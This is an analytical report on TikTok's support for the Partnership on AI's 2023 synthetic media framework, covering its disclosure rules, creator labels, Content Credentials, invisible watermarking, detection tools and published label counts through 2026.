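# TikTok and the Partnership on AI's Synthetic Media Framework

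## The February 2023 framework and what TikTok agreed to

Synthetic media are images, audio or video generated or modified, usually with artificial intelligence (AI), and often realistic enough to pass as real. On 27 February 2023 the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit whose partners include technology companies, academic institutions, civil society groups and news organizations, published a voluntary framework for synthetic media. *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) contains twenty recommended practices for the organizations that build the tools, the people who create the media and the channels that distribute them. TikTok, the short-video platform, was one of ten organizations that backed the framework at its launch.

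In *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*, a press release issued that day, Partnership on AI named the other nine. They were the software company Adobe, the AI developer OpenAI, the public broadcasters BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating app Bumble, the human rights organization WITNESS, and the startups Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher, which sell synthetic video and voices. TikTok was the only social media platform in the group. Meta joined in June 2023, together with Microsoft.

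Partnership on AI (PAI) drafted the framework between January 2022 and January 2023 with more than 50 organizations, including social media platforms, newsrooms, advocacy groups and universities. A steering committee and a working group each met every two weeks, and the public submitted comments. *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, the framework's website, describes the framework as "like a constitution, not a set of laws". It calls PAI the "primary arbiter" of the wording and says that PAI deliberately limited policymakers' role.

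PAI wrote the practices for audiovisual material, not text, and concentrated on highly realistic media. It acknowledged that audiences differ in what they find realistic and that crude fakes can also do harm, as in intimate image abuse. The practices leave open how much AI a video must contain before a platform needs to label it. PAI had still not settled this in July 2024, when *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024), its review of the first eleven case studies, listed a clearer threshold for "synthetic enough" among the matters for future versions.

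### The twenty practices

In Practices 1 to 3, PAI asks all parties to collaborate against harmful uses, to study which uses are responsible and which are harmful, and to pursue "reasonable mitigation strategies" when someone uses synthetic media to cause harm. It lists six techniques, such as inventing a realistic persona or showing a real person doing something they never did, and treats all of them as techniques that can be used for good or bad. An appendix lists fourteen harms, including financial fraud, voter suppression, blackmail and non-consensual sexual content. Under the framework, a fabricated clip of a politician is therefore objectionable if, for instance, it deceives people about how to vote, but not in itself.

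Much of the rest of the framework concerns disclosure, which PAI divides into two forms. Direct disclosure is a notice that the viewer or listener can perceive, such as a label, a spoken disclaimer or a visible watermark. Indirect disclosure is a signal inside the file, which can be metadata, an invisible watermark, or the signed record of origin and edits that software can attach under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). People scrolling through a feed can't see an indirect signal, but a platform's software can read it and add a label. The day after the launch, WITNESS pointed out that this involves many parties, since toolmakers have to add the information, creators have to leave it intact, and distributors have to let the audience see it.

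Practices 4 to 9 are for builders, the organizations that make the technology or infrastructure.

- **Practice 4:** tell users about the tools' capabilities, functionality, limitations and potential risks.
- **Practice 5:** take steps to give creators and distributors a means of disclosure.
- **Practice 6:** make "best efforts" to apply indirect disclosure when developing datasets, models and software.
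- **Practice 7:** support research into what data the industry could usefully collect and share.
- **Practice 8:** work on technologies whose output is as detectable as possible "without stifling innovation in photorealism", and whose watermarks or provenance records last.
- **Practice 9:** publish a policy on ethical use and its restrictions, and seek to enforce it.

PAI concedes in a note to practice 6 that durable disclosure is an open research problem. Practice 8 gives no rule for when photorealism and detectability conflict, so the builder must choose between them.

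Under practice 10, creators should be open about how they obtained consent from the people they depict, how they think about ethical use, and what synthetic content can and cannot do. Under practice 11, they should disclose synthetic elements, especially when not knowing about them would change how the audience perceives the content.

All distributors should disclose synthetic content from third parties when they "confidently detect" it (practice 12), and should publish a policy on synthetic media that they will adhere to and seek to enforce (practice 13). Their other duties depend on whether they are active distributors, such as broadcasters, which mostly carry their own material, or passive distributors, such as social media platforms, which mostly host other people's.

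Practices 14 to 17 resemble an editorial code for active distributors such as the BBC. Under them, a distributor should adjust promptly when it realizes it has unknowingly distributed harmful synthetic content. It should label and explain synthetic material so clearly that "no reasonable viewer or reader" could take it for real. It should also work toward recording the provenance of all its media, synthetic or not, and make sure that both the creator and the people depicted have consented to distribution. Leibowicz and Cardona describe how the BBC disclosed its use of AI to alter people's faces in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous. The narrator told the audience at the start, and a caption repeated the point whenever an altered face appeared.

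The BBC could do this because it controlled the film before anyone saw it. Practices 18 to 20, for passive distributors, deal with material that is already on the platform and that the host did not make. Under these practices, the platform should identify harmful synthetic media through "reasonable technical methods", user reports and staff. Once it knows of a harmful item, it should promptly label it, downrank it (show it to fewer people), remove it or intervene in some other way. It should also teach users about synthetic media and tell them which kinds they may post.

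PAI asks broadcasters, but not platforms, to check that the person in a video consented and to guarantee that no reasonable viewer will be misled. Checking consent for every upload would be impractical at TikTok's size. Practice 10 leaves that duty to the uploader, but TikTok's users never signed the framework. PAI's expectations of creators apply to those users only if TikTok writes them into its own rules, so practices 13 and 20 matter more than their mild wording suggests.

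### TikTok as distributor and builder

TikTok falls under two of these categories. PAI says its categories overlap and gives social media platforms as the example. It lists them as passive distributors and also as builders, alongside app stores and open-source developers.

As a distributor, TikTok decides whether to carry, label or remove the deepfakes (realistic fabrications of real people) that users upload. Such videos had been growing in popularity on the platform in the months around the launch, according to Tech Newsday's *TikTok updates content moderation policies* (2023).

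TikTok also offers its own AI tools. In August 2022 it released AI greenscreen, an effect that turns a typed prompt into a background image for videos. PetaPixel's *TikTok Brings Basic AI-Generated Art to the Masses* (2022) called the output rudimentary but said this made the effect safer, because a photorealistic generator would have let users make disturbing pictures in an app popular with children. The effect made TikTok a builder of synthetic media, but its abstract output was only marginally relevant to the framework, which is mainly concerned with realistic media.

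Bold Glamour, a more realistic effect that reshapes the user's face and adds makeup, tested practice 4 within two weeks of the launch. Gizmodo reported that the filter came from TikTok itself rather than an outside developer. On 10 March 2023, NPR reported in *Does the Bold Glamour filter push unrealistic beauty standards* that TikTok would not comment on the filter's design or discuss how it might worsen people's self-image. A spokesperson said instead that videos on the platform show when a creator has used such a filter.

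That marking is a form of direct disclosure, which counts in TikTok's favor under practice 5. TikTok's silence is harder to reconcile with practice 4, which covers functionality and potential risks, the two subjects the company declined to discuss. TikTok had not confirmed that Bold Glamour used AI, but the filter could still fall under PAI's definition, which covers modified media "commonly", and so not exclusively, made with AI.

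As both a builder and a distributor, TikTok is covered by fourteen of the twenty practices: the three general ones, six for builders, two for all distributors and three for passive distributors. The builder practices have received less attention. Leibowicz and Cardona call TikTok a distributor when they discuss its case study, and the passage they quote from it is an appeal to "Builders" to put more watermarks and metadata into their models, as if builders were other companies.

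### What a supporter undertakes

None of the fourteen is a condition of membership. When an organization joins, it formally agrees to take part in PAI's "community of practice" and to contribute a yearly case example or analysis that explores the framework in its technology or products. PAI's website adds that members are expected to attend one or two meetings in the first year. According to Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces Meta and Microsoft to Join Framework for Collective Action* (2023), members were to gather at a PAI forum that June to discuss case studies and work out more specific guidance on disclosure.

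PAI also states that it "will not be auditing or certifying organizations", and it describes the practices as suggestions. TikTok could therefore leave a detected deepfake unlabeled and formally remain in good standing. Failing to deliver a case study would breach what it had agreed to, but the framework contains no penalty even for that.

PAI chose this arrangement knowing that technology companies often promote voluntary rules to hold off regulation, as Leibowicz and Cardona acknowledge. They write that PAI could not compel anyone to follow the practices but could insist on the case studies, which civil society could use to hold companies to account once they were published. The argument has some force, because a company that has described its policy in public is easier to criticize for departing from it, but much depends on what the company chooses to describe. PAI's template was open-ended,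 so a supporter could write about general policy or one difficult decision in as much detail as it liked, although PAI pressed for more. The case studies have also not appeared every year as planned. PAI lists one from each of the ten launch partners on the framework's website, all from March 2024.

The wording of the practices also gives TikTok discretion over which videos to label. Suppose a detection model gives a video a score of 0.8, where 1 means certainly synthetic. Practice 12 sets no threshold for whether that counts as confident detection. If TikTok labels only videos above 0.99, it will mislabel few genuine videos but leave many synthetic ones unlabelled. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would catch more synthetic videos but put false labels on more genuine ones. TikTok sets the threshold, and no practice requires it to publish the threshold or the error rates.

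Some such qualifier is reasonable because PAI wants disclosure to be accurate, and a false "AI-generated" label can discredit real evidence. WITNESS works with people in conflict zones whose lives may depend on others believing the footage they share. But caution about errors does not explain a gap in the practices. PAI asks platforms to look for harmful synthetic media (practice 18) and to disclose any synthetic media they detect, harmful or not (practice 12). The text does not require platforms to look for harmless synthetic media, so a platform with a weak detector, or none, could leave nearly all of it unlabeled and still comply with practice 12.

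"Reasonable" works in a similar way. In law, court decisions build up a standard of what is reasonable, but here the signer judges its own methods and nobody reviews the judgment. Practice 19 applies only once a platform knows that it is carrying harmful media. That would reward platforms for not looking, but practice 18 gives them a separate duty to look. Outsiders can most easily check the provisions about publication, because anyone can see whether TikTok has a public policy on synthetic media, tells users what they may post, and offers them a way to label their own videos.

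Critics objected that the framework was voluntary. "Voluntary guidelines and principles rarely work," Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies deepfakes, told MIT Technology Review (2023) on the day of the launch. He wanted mandatory watermarks on all AI-generated content, whereas practice 6 asks for best efforts, and he wanted app stores and cloud providers to ban services that people use to make non-consensual sexual imagery. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now criticized the guidelines for not mentioning toxic material in training data. WITNESS, a launch partner, stressed that the document was not a legal framework and did not replace legislation or enforcement. PAI presents the practices as a complement to regulation, but little regulation existed in this area in early 2023, when the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act.

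### What TikTok said in 2023

In the press release, Chris Roberts, TikTok's head of integrity and authenticity policy, said that the company was "proud to support" the practices and that synthetic media brought both creative opportunities and "unique safety considerations". He said TikTok looked forward to working with others in its industry on approaches that "empower creative expression by increasing transparency and guarding against potential risks".

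Roberts named no product, date, number or individual practice in the statement. He did not say that TikTok would label AI-generated videos, change its rules or add signals to the output of its own effects. The only future action he mentioned was collaboration, which is roughly what the community of practice requires. None of the ten partners set a measurable target. The BBC came slightly closer to a commitment when it spoke of reflecting the work in its editorial guidelines "as appropriate".

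Three weeks later, on 21 March, TikTok announced specific changes to its rules that would take effect on 21 April. De Bailliencourt (2023), TikTok's global head of product policy, described them in *Helping creators understand our rules with refreshed Community Guidelines*. The first change she listed was to "advance" the rules on synthetic media. She credited advice from more than 100 organizations and named one of them, TikTok's US Content Advisory Council. She did not mention PAI or the framework. The executive summary of TikTok's report to the EU for the first half of 2023, *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, also covers the new policy without mentioning PAI.

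These statements do not support the conclusion that TikTok changed its rules because it had signed the framework, though the timing suggests it. An overhaul that involved more than 100 organizations was probably under way before 27 February, and Tech Newsday attributed the new rules to the threat of a ban in the United States. TikTok has since been readier to mention the framework. It called itself a "founding member" in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025), where it also announced that it had become a sponsor of PAI. The March 2024 case study is more direct evidence of the framework's influence. PAI's introduction to it, *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, credits the framework with giving TikTok a set of references for how people could use synthetic media harmfully.

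## TikTok's first labeling rules and its case study, 2023 to March 2024

### From a deepfake ban to a disclosure rule

TikTok restricted deepfakes before it asked anyone to label them. According to Axios' *Tech platforms struggle to police deepfakes* (2020), it updated its misinformation policy in January 2020, in the same week as Facebook and Reddit, as pressure grew ahead of that year's US elections. On 5 August, Pappas, then TikTok's general manager in the United States, announced a more explicit ban in *Combating misinformation and election interference on TikTok* (2020). It covered fabricated or altered material that distorted "the truth of events" and could do harm by misleading people. Pappas said the guidelines already broadly covered such content and that the new wording made this clearer.

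The 2020 ban applied only to content that was deceptive and harmful. Pappas did not mention labels, and a realistic AI video that misled nobody could stay up without one.

TikTok's Community Guidelines that took effect on 21 April 2023 added a disclosure rule: "Synthetic or manipulated media that shows realistic scenes must be clearly disclosed." TikTok defined synthetic media as content created or modified by AI, and said that realistic scenes include fake people, places or events that look real. Users could comply by adding a sticker or caption with a word such as "synthetic", "fake", "not real" or "altered". TikTok later filed the full guidelines with California's attorney general as an annex to its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2024).

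TikTok banned some synthetic media even when it was labeled, including any that showed the face or voice of a real person under 18 or a real adult who was not a public figure. It gave "more latitude" to depictions of public figures, meaning adults with a significant public role, such as politicians, business leaders and celebrities. Users could show a celebrity doing a popular TikTok dance or put a historical figure in a history lesson. They could not make a public figure appear to endorse a product or a political cause, or use the likeness in a way that broke another rule, such as those on hate speech or sexual exploitation. TikTok also kept its ban on material edited or spliced, with or without AI, in a way that might mislead people about real events.

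The ban on depicting private adults had no exception for consent. Read literally, it prohibited users from running their own faces through an AI filter. TikTok almost certainly did not intend this, since it offered such filters itself. The company has since narrowed the wording. In TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*, the ban covers private adults' likenesses only when someone uses them without permission.

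EU DisinfoLab (2023), a disinformation research group, compared the major platforms' policies that September and found that only Facebook's and TikTok's disinformation policies mentioned AI directly.

### The toggle and the creator label

For the first few months, uploaders had to write their own disclosures. On 8 August 2023 Matt Navarra, a social media commentator, posted screenshots of a new switch for labeling synthetic media on TikTok's upload screen, just below the one for declaring advertising. Tubefilter (2023) reported that the switch came with instructions to label such material to comply with the guidelines and avoid having it taken down. Tubefilter also complained that TikTok was not clear about what "realistic scenes" meant, and guessed that the rule covered both a generated picture of a river that does not exist and an AI voiceover.

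TikTok formally launched the switch on 19 September as a label for creators. TikTok's *New labels for disclosing AI-generated content* (2023) said that creators could apply the label to anything AI had completely generated or significantly edited. They had to disclose only content with realistic images, audio or video, and they could still use a sticker or caption to do so. The mention of audio supported Tubefilter's guess about voiceovers, at least for realistic voices.

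Creators could therefore use the label on more content than they were required to label. Music Business Worldwide reported in *TikTok says it’s working on automatic AI content detection* that users had to label any content created or significantly edited with AI. Partnership on AI, which published the framework, also leaves out realism in its summary of TikTok's case study, where it describes the toggle as something for creators to use "whenever" they post content that is wholly generated or significantly edited with generative AI. Given these omissions, many uploaders probably overlooked the distinction.

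TikTok chose the term "AI-generated" with help from David Rand, an MIT researcher who studies how viewers perceive different AI labels. He said his team had found that people across demographic groups worldwide understood the term as applying to content that AI had generated. That is a good reason to use it for wholly synthetic videos, but a weaker one for using it on real videos that someone has significantly edited with AI, which TikTok labeled the same way.

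In the same week, TikTok began testing an automatic version of the label and started adding "AI" to the names of its own AI effects. The renaming addressed a complaint from some critics, reported by Music Business Worldwide, that TikTok did not at first disclose that Bold Glamour, a face-altering filter from earlier that year, used AI. In the announcement, TikTok also said it had "committed to" the Partnership on AI (PAI) framework in February.

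TikTok's policy was to remove realistic AI videos that weren't labeled. It listed them under "not allowed", alongside the banned deepfakes. Adam Presser, its head of operations and trust and safety, confirmed the policy in a May 2024 interview with Stephen Nellis, saying that if realistic AI-generated content appeared on the platform without a label, "we will remove it". TikTok told California that an account can also receive a strike, depending on the severity of the violation, and that it permanently bans accounts with too many strikes. Users can appeal.

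On paper, this rule was stricter than the framework, in which PAI suggests labeling, downranking or removing *harmful* synthetic media. TikTok could remove a harmless video just because it lacked a label. How often it did so in 2023 is unclear. It reported removing 235,130 videos in the United States as misinformation in the last three months of that year, but California's reporting categories do not include undisclosed synthetic media.

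### Where the line fell

The following invented examples show how the rules applied in late 2023.

| Clip | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A woman films herself cooking, and an AI filter lightly smooths her skin | No label required |
| AI generates a realistic flood in a town that does not exist | Label required |
| AI generates the same flood as a cartoon | Label optional |
| A user presents the realistic flood as live footage from a real city | Banned, even with a label, if it could cause panic |
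| AI makes a real senator appear to endorse a candidate | Banned, even with a label |

The video of the invented town clearly needs a label because it shows a fake place and a fake event that look real. This is true even though the video harms nobody and its maker never claimed it was genuine.

The cooking video is harder to classify. It meets TikTok's definition of synthetic media because AI has modified it, but it does not show a fake person, place or event, since the woman, the kitchen and the meal all exist. It also falls outside the intended use of the creator label because light smoothing is not a significant edit.

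Suppose she now uses stronger tools. If she replaces her kitchen with a realistic villa, she has to disclose it because the place is fake. If she keeps the kitchen but narrows her jaw and enlarges her eyes, it is unclear whether she must. She is a real person who no longer looks like herself, and TikTok did not say how much alteration makes a person "fake" or counts as "significant". TikTok labeled videos made with its own effects, but if she used an outside app, disclosure was up to her.

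### The case study

TikTok chose this difficulty as a subject of its case study, which PAI published in March 2024. PAI summarizes the case in three points, and Leibowicz and Cardona quote two passages from it in their analysis. According to the summary, TikTok wanted to let people be creative with generative AI while preventing misuse, and one of its challenges was "where to draw the line for requiring users to disclose synthetic content". Neither the summary nor the quoted passages give an example of a video that TikTok found hard to classify.

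TikTok required a label on content made or edited with AI only if it looked realistic. Requiring one for every use of AI would have covered vast numbers of trivial edits and made the label less informative, and realistic videos are the most likely to fool people. But TikTok left uploaders to judge what looked realistic, and because they know their video is artificial, they may not be good judges of whether a stranger would notice.

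TikTok used the framework as a reference on harmful uses of synthetic media, but PAI does not specify which of the fourteen harms in its appendix the company consulted. The 2023 rules address several of them. The ban on fake endorsements addresses financial fraud and election manipulation, and the ban on depicting private people addresses impersonation, bullying and non-consensual sexual content. This overlap at most suggests that the framework influenced the rules, since TikTok had rules against harassment and election misinformation before it joined.

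It is also incomplete. PAI's list includes market manipulation, corporate sabotage and damage to reputations, whereas TikTok's misinformation policy excluded "commercial and reputational harm". TikTok's terms of service did prohibit defamatory material, which narrows the gap. But a fake video that misrepresents a company's finances still fits PAI's list better than TikTok's misinformation policy, so TikTok would probably have had to rely on its separate ban on misleading edits.

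TikTok seems to have relied on a toggle because a platform can label a video automatically only if it can tell that the video is synthetic, and in 2023 few files carried a reliable signal. Leibowicz and Cardona could name only two image generators that attached provenance records under the C2PA standard, Adobe's Firefly and OpenAI's DALL·E, and DALL·E had started only in 2024. TikTok asked builders for more metadata and watermarks, which it wrote "would greatly benefit our detection and labeling efforts". Uploaders usually know whether AI was involved, even when the file carries no signal. The toggle also fit the framework, in which PAI asks builders to provide means of disclosure and creators to use them.

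But a toggle works only if uploaders use it, and someone who posts a fake video to deceive people has good reason not to. TikTok could not punish the omission unless it detected the video some other way. Metadata would help with uploaders who are careless or don't know the rule, but less with determined ones, who can use tools that add no signal. Leibowicz and Cardona accept that there will always be bad actors, but argue that this should not stop toolmakers from adding signals.

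TikTok's request would have been more persuasive if the company had already done the same for its own content. TikTok (2024) announced only in May 2024 that it would begin attaching C2PA's Content Credentials to videos over the following months.

In the other quoted passage, TikTok wrote that it could not separate its disclosure efforts from explaining to users the reasons for labeling AI-generated content and for asking them to label theirs. At the September launch, it had promised educational videos about the label. Leibowicz and Cardona agree that labels need public education to work, but say that accounts of such programs rarely describe their effects in detail. They ask companies to share data on how well different labels and educational efforts work.

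### What PAI concluded from the eleven cases

On 12 March 2024, PAI published its analysis of eleven cases, ten from the launch partners and one of its own about deepfakes in elections. Leibowicz and Cardona found that some cases gave specific examples of the tension between creativity and safety, while others "offered only broad acknowledgment" that it existed. They do not name the organizations they meant, and they write about TikTok only that it emphasized supporting creative expression alongside reducing harm.

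They do identify more specific cases. Synthesia, which sells AI video, described a "gray zone" that included misleading videos about sexual health and cryptocurrency. The dating app Bumble considered a member who edits a profile photo to show a place they have never visited, which is false but not necessarily malicious. Other companies can compare their own difficult decisions with examples like these. A general statement that Bumble tries to balance expression and safety would give them almost no guidance on how to handle such a photo.

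PAI also favored broader disclosure than TikTok required. Leibowicz and Cardona argue that creators should label even artistic synthetic media by default, because it can cause unintended harm, but that the label should suit the work and not spoil it. They cite TikTok's toggle approvingly as one way to do this, though TikTok's rules did not require the maker of an obviously unreal AI animation to use it. In its own case, the voice-cloning company Respeecher cautioned that an overt label on a character's synthetic voice may break the audience's immersion in the story.

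For future versions of the framework, PAI considered advising organizations to use more than one method of disclosure, so that each could make up for the others' weaknesses. It did not settle when a video becomes "synthetic enough" to need a label. The question was still open a year later, when PAI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) called for industry-wide thresholds to separate material edits from immaterial ones. TikTok therefore had no agreed standard to adopt in 2023, and its terms were vague partly for that reason and partly because of its own choices.

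In its 2025 recommendations, PAI also advises platforms to provide context about a video's origin and "not just binary labels". Google had raised a related objection in a later case study. Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure* summarizes Google's view that a simple label stating whether AI made or edited something can sometimes make it harder for people to judge whether to trust it. TikTok's creator label was this kind of label. In the flood example above, viewers would learn from it that AI was involved but not that the town was imaginary.

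PAI made case studies compulsory in response to the criticism that voluntary frameworks lack accountability, but Leibowicz and Cardona also acknowledge the limits of this approach. They write that voluntary commitments alone will not guarantee that institutions document their difficult decisions, and that making such records common will probably take more than this exercise. They hoped that civil society groups outside PAI would eventually be able to press the companies for more specific details.

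### The yearly reports

Despite the framework's yearly schedule, PAI's archive contains only one case from TikTok, its March 2024 case. TikTok says it co-published "a case study" with PAI. In November 2025, TikTok (2025) wrote that it had "shared public updates on how we live up to" the framework, but it didn't name a second case study.

PAI seems to have settled for one case study per organization, including TikTok, although a yearly schedule would have produced at least two from every launch partner by 2025. It did publish further cases, including those from Google, the technology nonprofit Meedan and the digital democracy group Code for Africa, but they came from organizations that joined after the launch. By 2025 the framework had 18 supporters, and PAI counted it as an achievement that each had submitted a case study.

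TikTok has continued to publish some information through other channels. In a March 2025 update on its work under the European Union's disinformation code, TikTok (2025) stated that it had removed more than 51,618 synthetic media videos for breaking its policies in the second half of 2024. PAI does not ask its supporters for such figures.

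## Automatic labels, file metadata and watermarks, May 2024 to 2026

The creator label depended on uploaders applying it, and Engadget's *TikTok will automatically label more AI-generated content in its app* pointed out that the disclosure rule was particularly hard to enforce when uploaders used other companies' AI tools. On 9 May 2024 TikTok began to address the problem by reading Content Credentials, the signed records that some AI tools attach to their output.

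### Reading and writing Content Credentials

When a participating tool exports an image or video, it writes metadata into the file that records where and how someone made or edited it. Creators can include their names or stay anonymous. The tool also adds a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the content, so that software can detect later changes to the content or the record (Goldman, *TikTok will automatically label AI-generated posts using Adobe’s Content Credentials*, 2024). When a user uploads the file, TikTok checks it for this record. If the record shows that AI generated the content, TikTok displays the label "AI-generated" under the account's username (MacRumors, *TikTok Becomes First Social Network to Auto Label AI-Generated Content*, 2024).

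A hash exposes tampering, but people can still delete the whole record. A screen recording, for example, is a new file without the original's metadata. TikTok acknowledged in November 2025 that labels that rely on metadata can disappear when people edit a video elsewhere or upload it again.

The system also depends on toolmakers. In May 2024, Goldman listed Adobe, OpenAI's DALL·E, three Microsoft products and the voice-cloning company Respeecher among those attaching Content Credentials. TikTok's *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024) warned that automatic labels might increase only gradually, because files had to carry the metadata first. Dana Rao, Adobe's general counsel, told Goldman that the standard was meant to let people prove that their content was authentic, not to identify everything made with AI. A file without Content Credentials may therefore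 be real or synthetic.

TikTok promised to attach Content Credentials to its own content, a kind of disclosure that practice 6 asks of builders. The credentials were meant to stay on downloaded files, so that anyone could look up a video's origin on C2PA's Verify site and other platforms could label it automatically. It is unclear when TikTok started attaching them. In November 2025 it still said on its policy page that it was "working to attach them", but in its announcement that month it said it would continue to add them.

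### A watermark only TikTok can read

In the same announcement, TikTok said that in the following weeks it would add invisible watermarks to videos made with its own AI tools, such as AI Editor Pro, and to uploads that arrived with Content Credentials. Because these watermarks are part of the picture or sound itself, they can survive when someone removes the metadata and reposts the video. TikTok could then detect the watermark and restore the label. The company gave no figures for how often the watermark survives cropping, compression or re-recording.

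The rollout may have varied by region. In an announcement for Africa on 10 March 2026, TikTok (2026) still wrote that watermarking would begin "over the coming weeks", though it may have reused the old text. By July it listed watermarks among the methods it had used to label videos.

TikTok said that the watermark was harder for others to remove because "only we can read" it. Secrecy does help, since people who can't detect a watermark can't easily tell whether they have erased it. But a secret watermark fits poorly with practice 5, under which builders should give distributors a means of disclosure. If a video made with AI Editor Pro loses its metadata on the way to another platform, that platform cannot use TikTok's watermark to label it.

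TikTok partly opened the system on 19 November 2026, when it announced a free public checker. Anyone can upload an image, video or audio file, even without a TikTok account. *TikTok lanza un detector de vídeos creados con su propia IA* (Elia, 2026) reported that the checker looks for Content Credentials and for VeraDura, TikTok's name for its invisible watermark. According to *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* (Kitson, 2026), it also covers CapCut, Dreamina, Pippit and Hypic, apps from TikTok's parent company ByteDance. TikTok said the checker shows whether a file was "generated or edited with TikTok’s AI creation features" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls*). It is not a general AI detector, and Elia noted that a file with no marks is not necessarily authentic.

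A journalist can now check a suspicious video from another site, but only by uploading the file, so the checker is of little use to a platform that needs to label millions of uploads. The checker may also help people remove the watermark, because they can submit altered versions until it no longer detects the mark.

### One video, three uploads

Suppose a user asks an AI generator for a realistic video of a flood in an invented town. TikTok's rules require the video to be labeled.

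In the first upload, the file reaches TikTok with the generator's Content Credentials intact. TikTok reads them and labels the video even if the uploader doesn't use the creator label. Under the November 2025 plan, TikTok also adds its own watermark to help it identify the video in later uploads.

In the second, someone has stripped the metadata. If they did this after downloading the flood video from TikTok, the watermark may remain and TikTok can label the new copy. If they stripped the original before it reached TikTok, it had no TikTok watermark. Rao told Goldman that Content Credentials combine metadata with watermarks and digital fingerprints, which could in principle help recover a lost record, but TikTok has described only its use of the metadata.

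In the third case, the user made the video with a tool that adds no signal, so TikTok has nothing to read and, under its stated plan, no reason to add a watermark. The label then depends on the uploader or on a detection model, software that estimates from the content itself whether AI made the video. TikTok disclosed little about these models at first. When Senator Mark Warner asked in May 2024 what classifiers it was developing, TikTok (2024) replied that it "continues to develop and test models" for detecting and moderating AI-generated content. By November 2025, it listed detection models among its labeling methods.

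| Mechanism | Metadata intact | Metadata stripped | No metadata ever added | Relevant practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator label | If the uploader uses it | If the uploader uses it | If the uploader uses it | 5 (builder), 11 (creator) |
| Content Credentials | Yes | No | No | 6 (builder), 12 (distributor) |
| Invisible watermark | Yes, on later uploads | Only if TikTok added it earlier and it survived | No | 6 and 8 (builder), 12 (distributor) |
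| Detection model | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | 12 and, for harmful media, 18 (distributor) |

Practice 12 applies when a platform can "confidently detect" synthetic media. In the letter to Warner, TikTok wrote that it could use Content Credentials to "confidently recognize" AI-generated content, so it would have difficulty arguing that it may leave a file unlabeled when the file's credentials identify it as AI-generated. TikTok has more discretion when it uses a detection model, because it sets the threshold.

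In 2025 TikTok also began to show viewers whether a label came from the creator, from its AI detection or from its own AI tools. Knowing the source is useful because a creator's disclosure is usually stronger evidence of AI use than a detection model's estimate.

### The feed control

In November 2025, TikTok also announced a control over how much AI-generated content people see in their For You feed, the stream of videos that TikTok recommends. It put the control in Manage Topics, where users could already adjust more than ten categories, such as dance and sports. Users can ask for more or less AI-generated content but can't remove it completely, because TikTok designed the setting to adjust the mix of videos rather than remove a category.

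The control writes nothing into a file and adds no label. TikTok did not explain which signals the control relies on, but it can only reduce videos that the company has identified as AI-generated. The flood video from the third upload could therefore remain unlabeled and unaffected by the control. None of the twenty practices calls for a setting like this, so TikTok went beyond the framework, at least on paper. In July 2026, TikTok still described the feature as a test in an announcement reprinted in ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee*.

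Practice 20 asks platforms to teach users about synthetic media. TikTok set up a $2 million fund in November 2025 for experts to make educational videos, and by July 2026 it had committed more than $4 million. It reported over 200 million views, but view counts don't show whether viewers understood the labels better.

### What the label counts measure

TikTok has published several figures on its labels:

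| Date | Figure |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 37 million creators had used the creator label |
| November 2025 | More than 1.3 billion videos labeled |
| July 2026 | More than 3 billion videos labeled |
| November 2026 | More than 5 billion videos labeled |

The first figure counts people, some of whom may have used the label only once, so it is not comparable with the others. The later figures suggest that labeling accelerated. TikTok added roughly 1.7 billion labels in the eight months to July 2026 and another 2 billion in the next four. It may have been catching a larger share of AI videos, or people may have been uploading many more of them.

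Coverage is the share of AI videos on the platform that have a label. TikTok has published a figure close to the number of labeled AI videos, but not the total number of AI videos. If users had uploaded 6 billion AI videos by July 2026, 3 billion labels would mean coverage of about half, but with 30 billion uploads it would be a tenth. These fractions assume that every label was correct, but some may be on genuine footage.

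The totals also combine easy and hard cases. TikTok can easily label a video made with its own effects because it knows where the video came from, but finding an unmarked video from an outside tool is hard. Since the labels now show their source, TikTok presumably has the data to publish separate counts. To estimate what share of AI videos are labeled, it would also need to check a random sample of uploads for AI videos without labels. Outside researchers have tried smaller tests of this kind, and their results were much less favorable to TikTok.

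*TikTok上线AI深度伪造检测工具，为创造者推出“肖像检测”功能* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported a November 2026 figure from TikTok, which said it had removed more than 99% of rule-breaking AI content before any user reported it. This figure has a similar weakness, because TikTok cannot count violations that neither it nor its users noticed. The percentage presumably describes only the content TikTok found.

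### Sponsorship and standards

In November 2025 TikTok announced that it had become a sponsor of PAI and joined two of its steering committees, which study AI in relation to enterprise and to human connection. It did not disclose the amount. Neither committee is specifically about synthetic media, and TikTok announced no new duties under the framework. PAI now receives money from a company whose conduct it might want to criticize, though the sponsorship does not compromise a formal inspection, because PAI does not audit its supporters.

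TikTok had been a General Member of C2PA since 2024, and on 10 July 2026 it announced that it was joining the coalition's Steering Committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). C2PA (2026) confirmed the move on 27 July and said TikTok would help guide the standard's technical development. As a committee member, TikTok can press for the wider use of metadata that it requested in its case study, but it cannot make toolmakers outside C2PA adopt the standard.

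In November 2026 TikTok also began a global rollout of likeness detection, an optional tool that alerts public figures and eligible creators to AI videos that may use their image without consent. They can report the videos to TikTok, according to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). The tool is relevant to practice 18, which recommends that platforms look for harmful synthetic media, but it protects only people who qualify and sign up.

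### The US joint venture

Since 22 January 2026 a separate company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, has operated TikTok in the United States. ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake in the venture. Silver Lake's founding announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, says the venture has authority over trust and safety policy and content moderation for American users, but doesn't mention AI labels or PAI. The venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, said in 2024, when he was TikTok's head of trust and safety, that the company would remove unlabeled realistic AI content.

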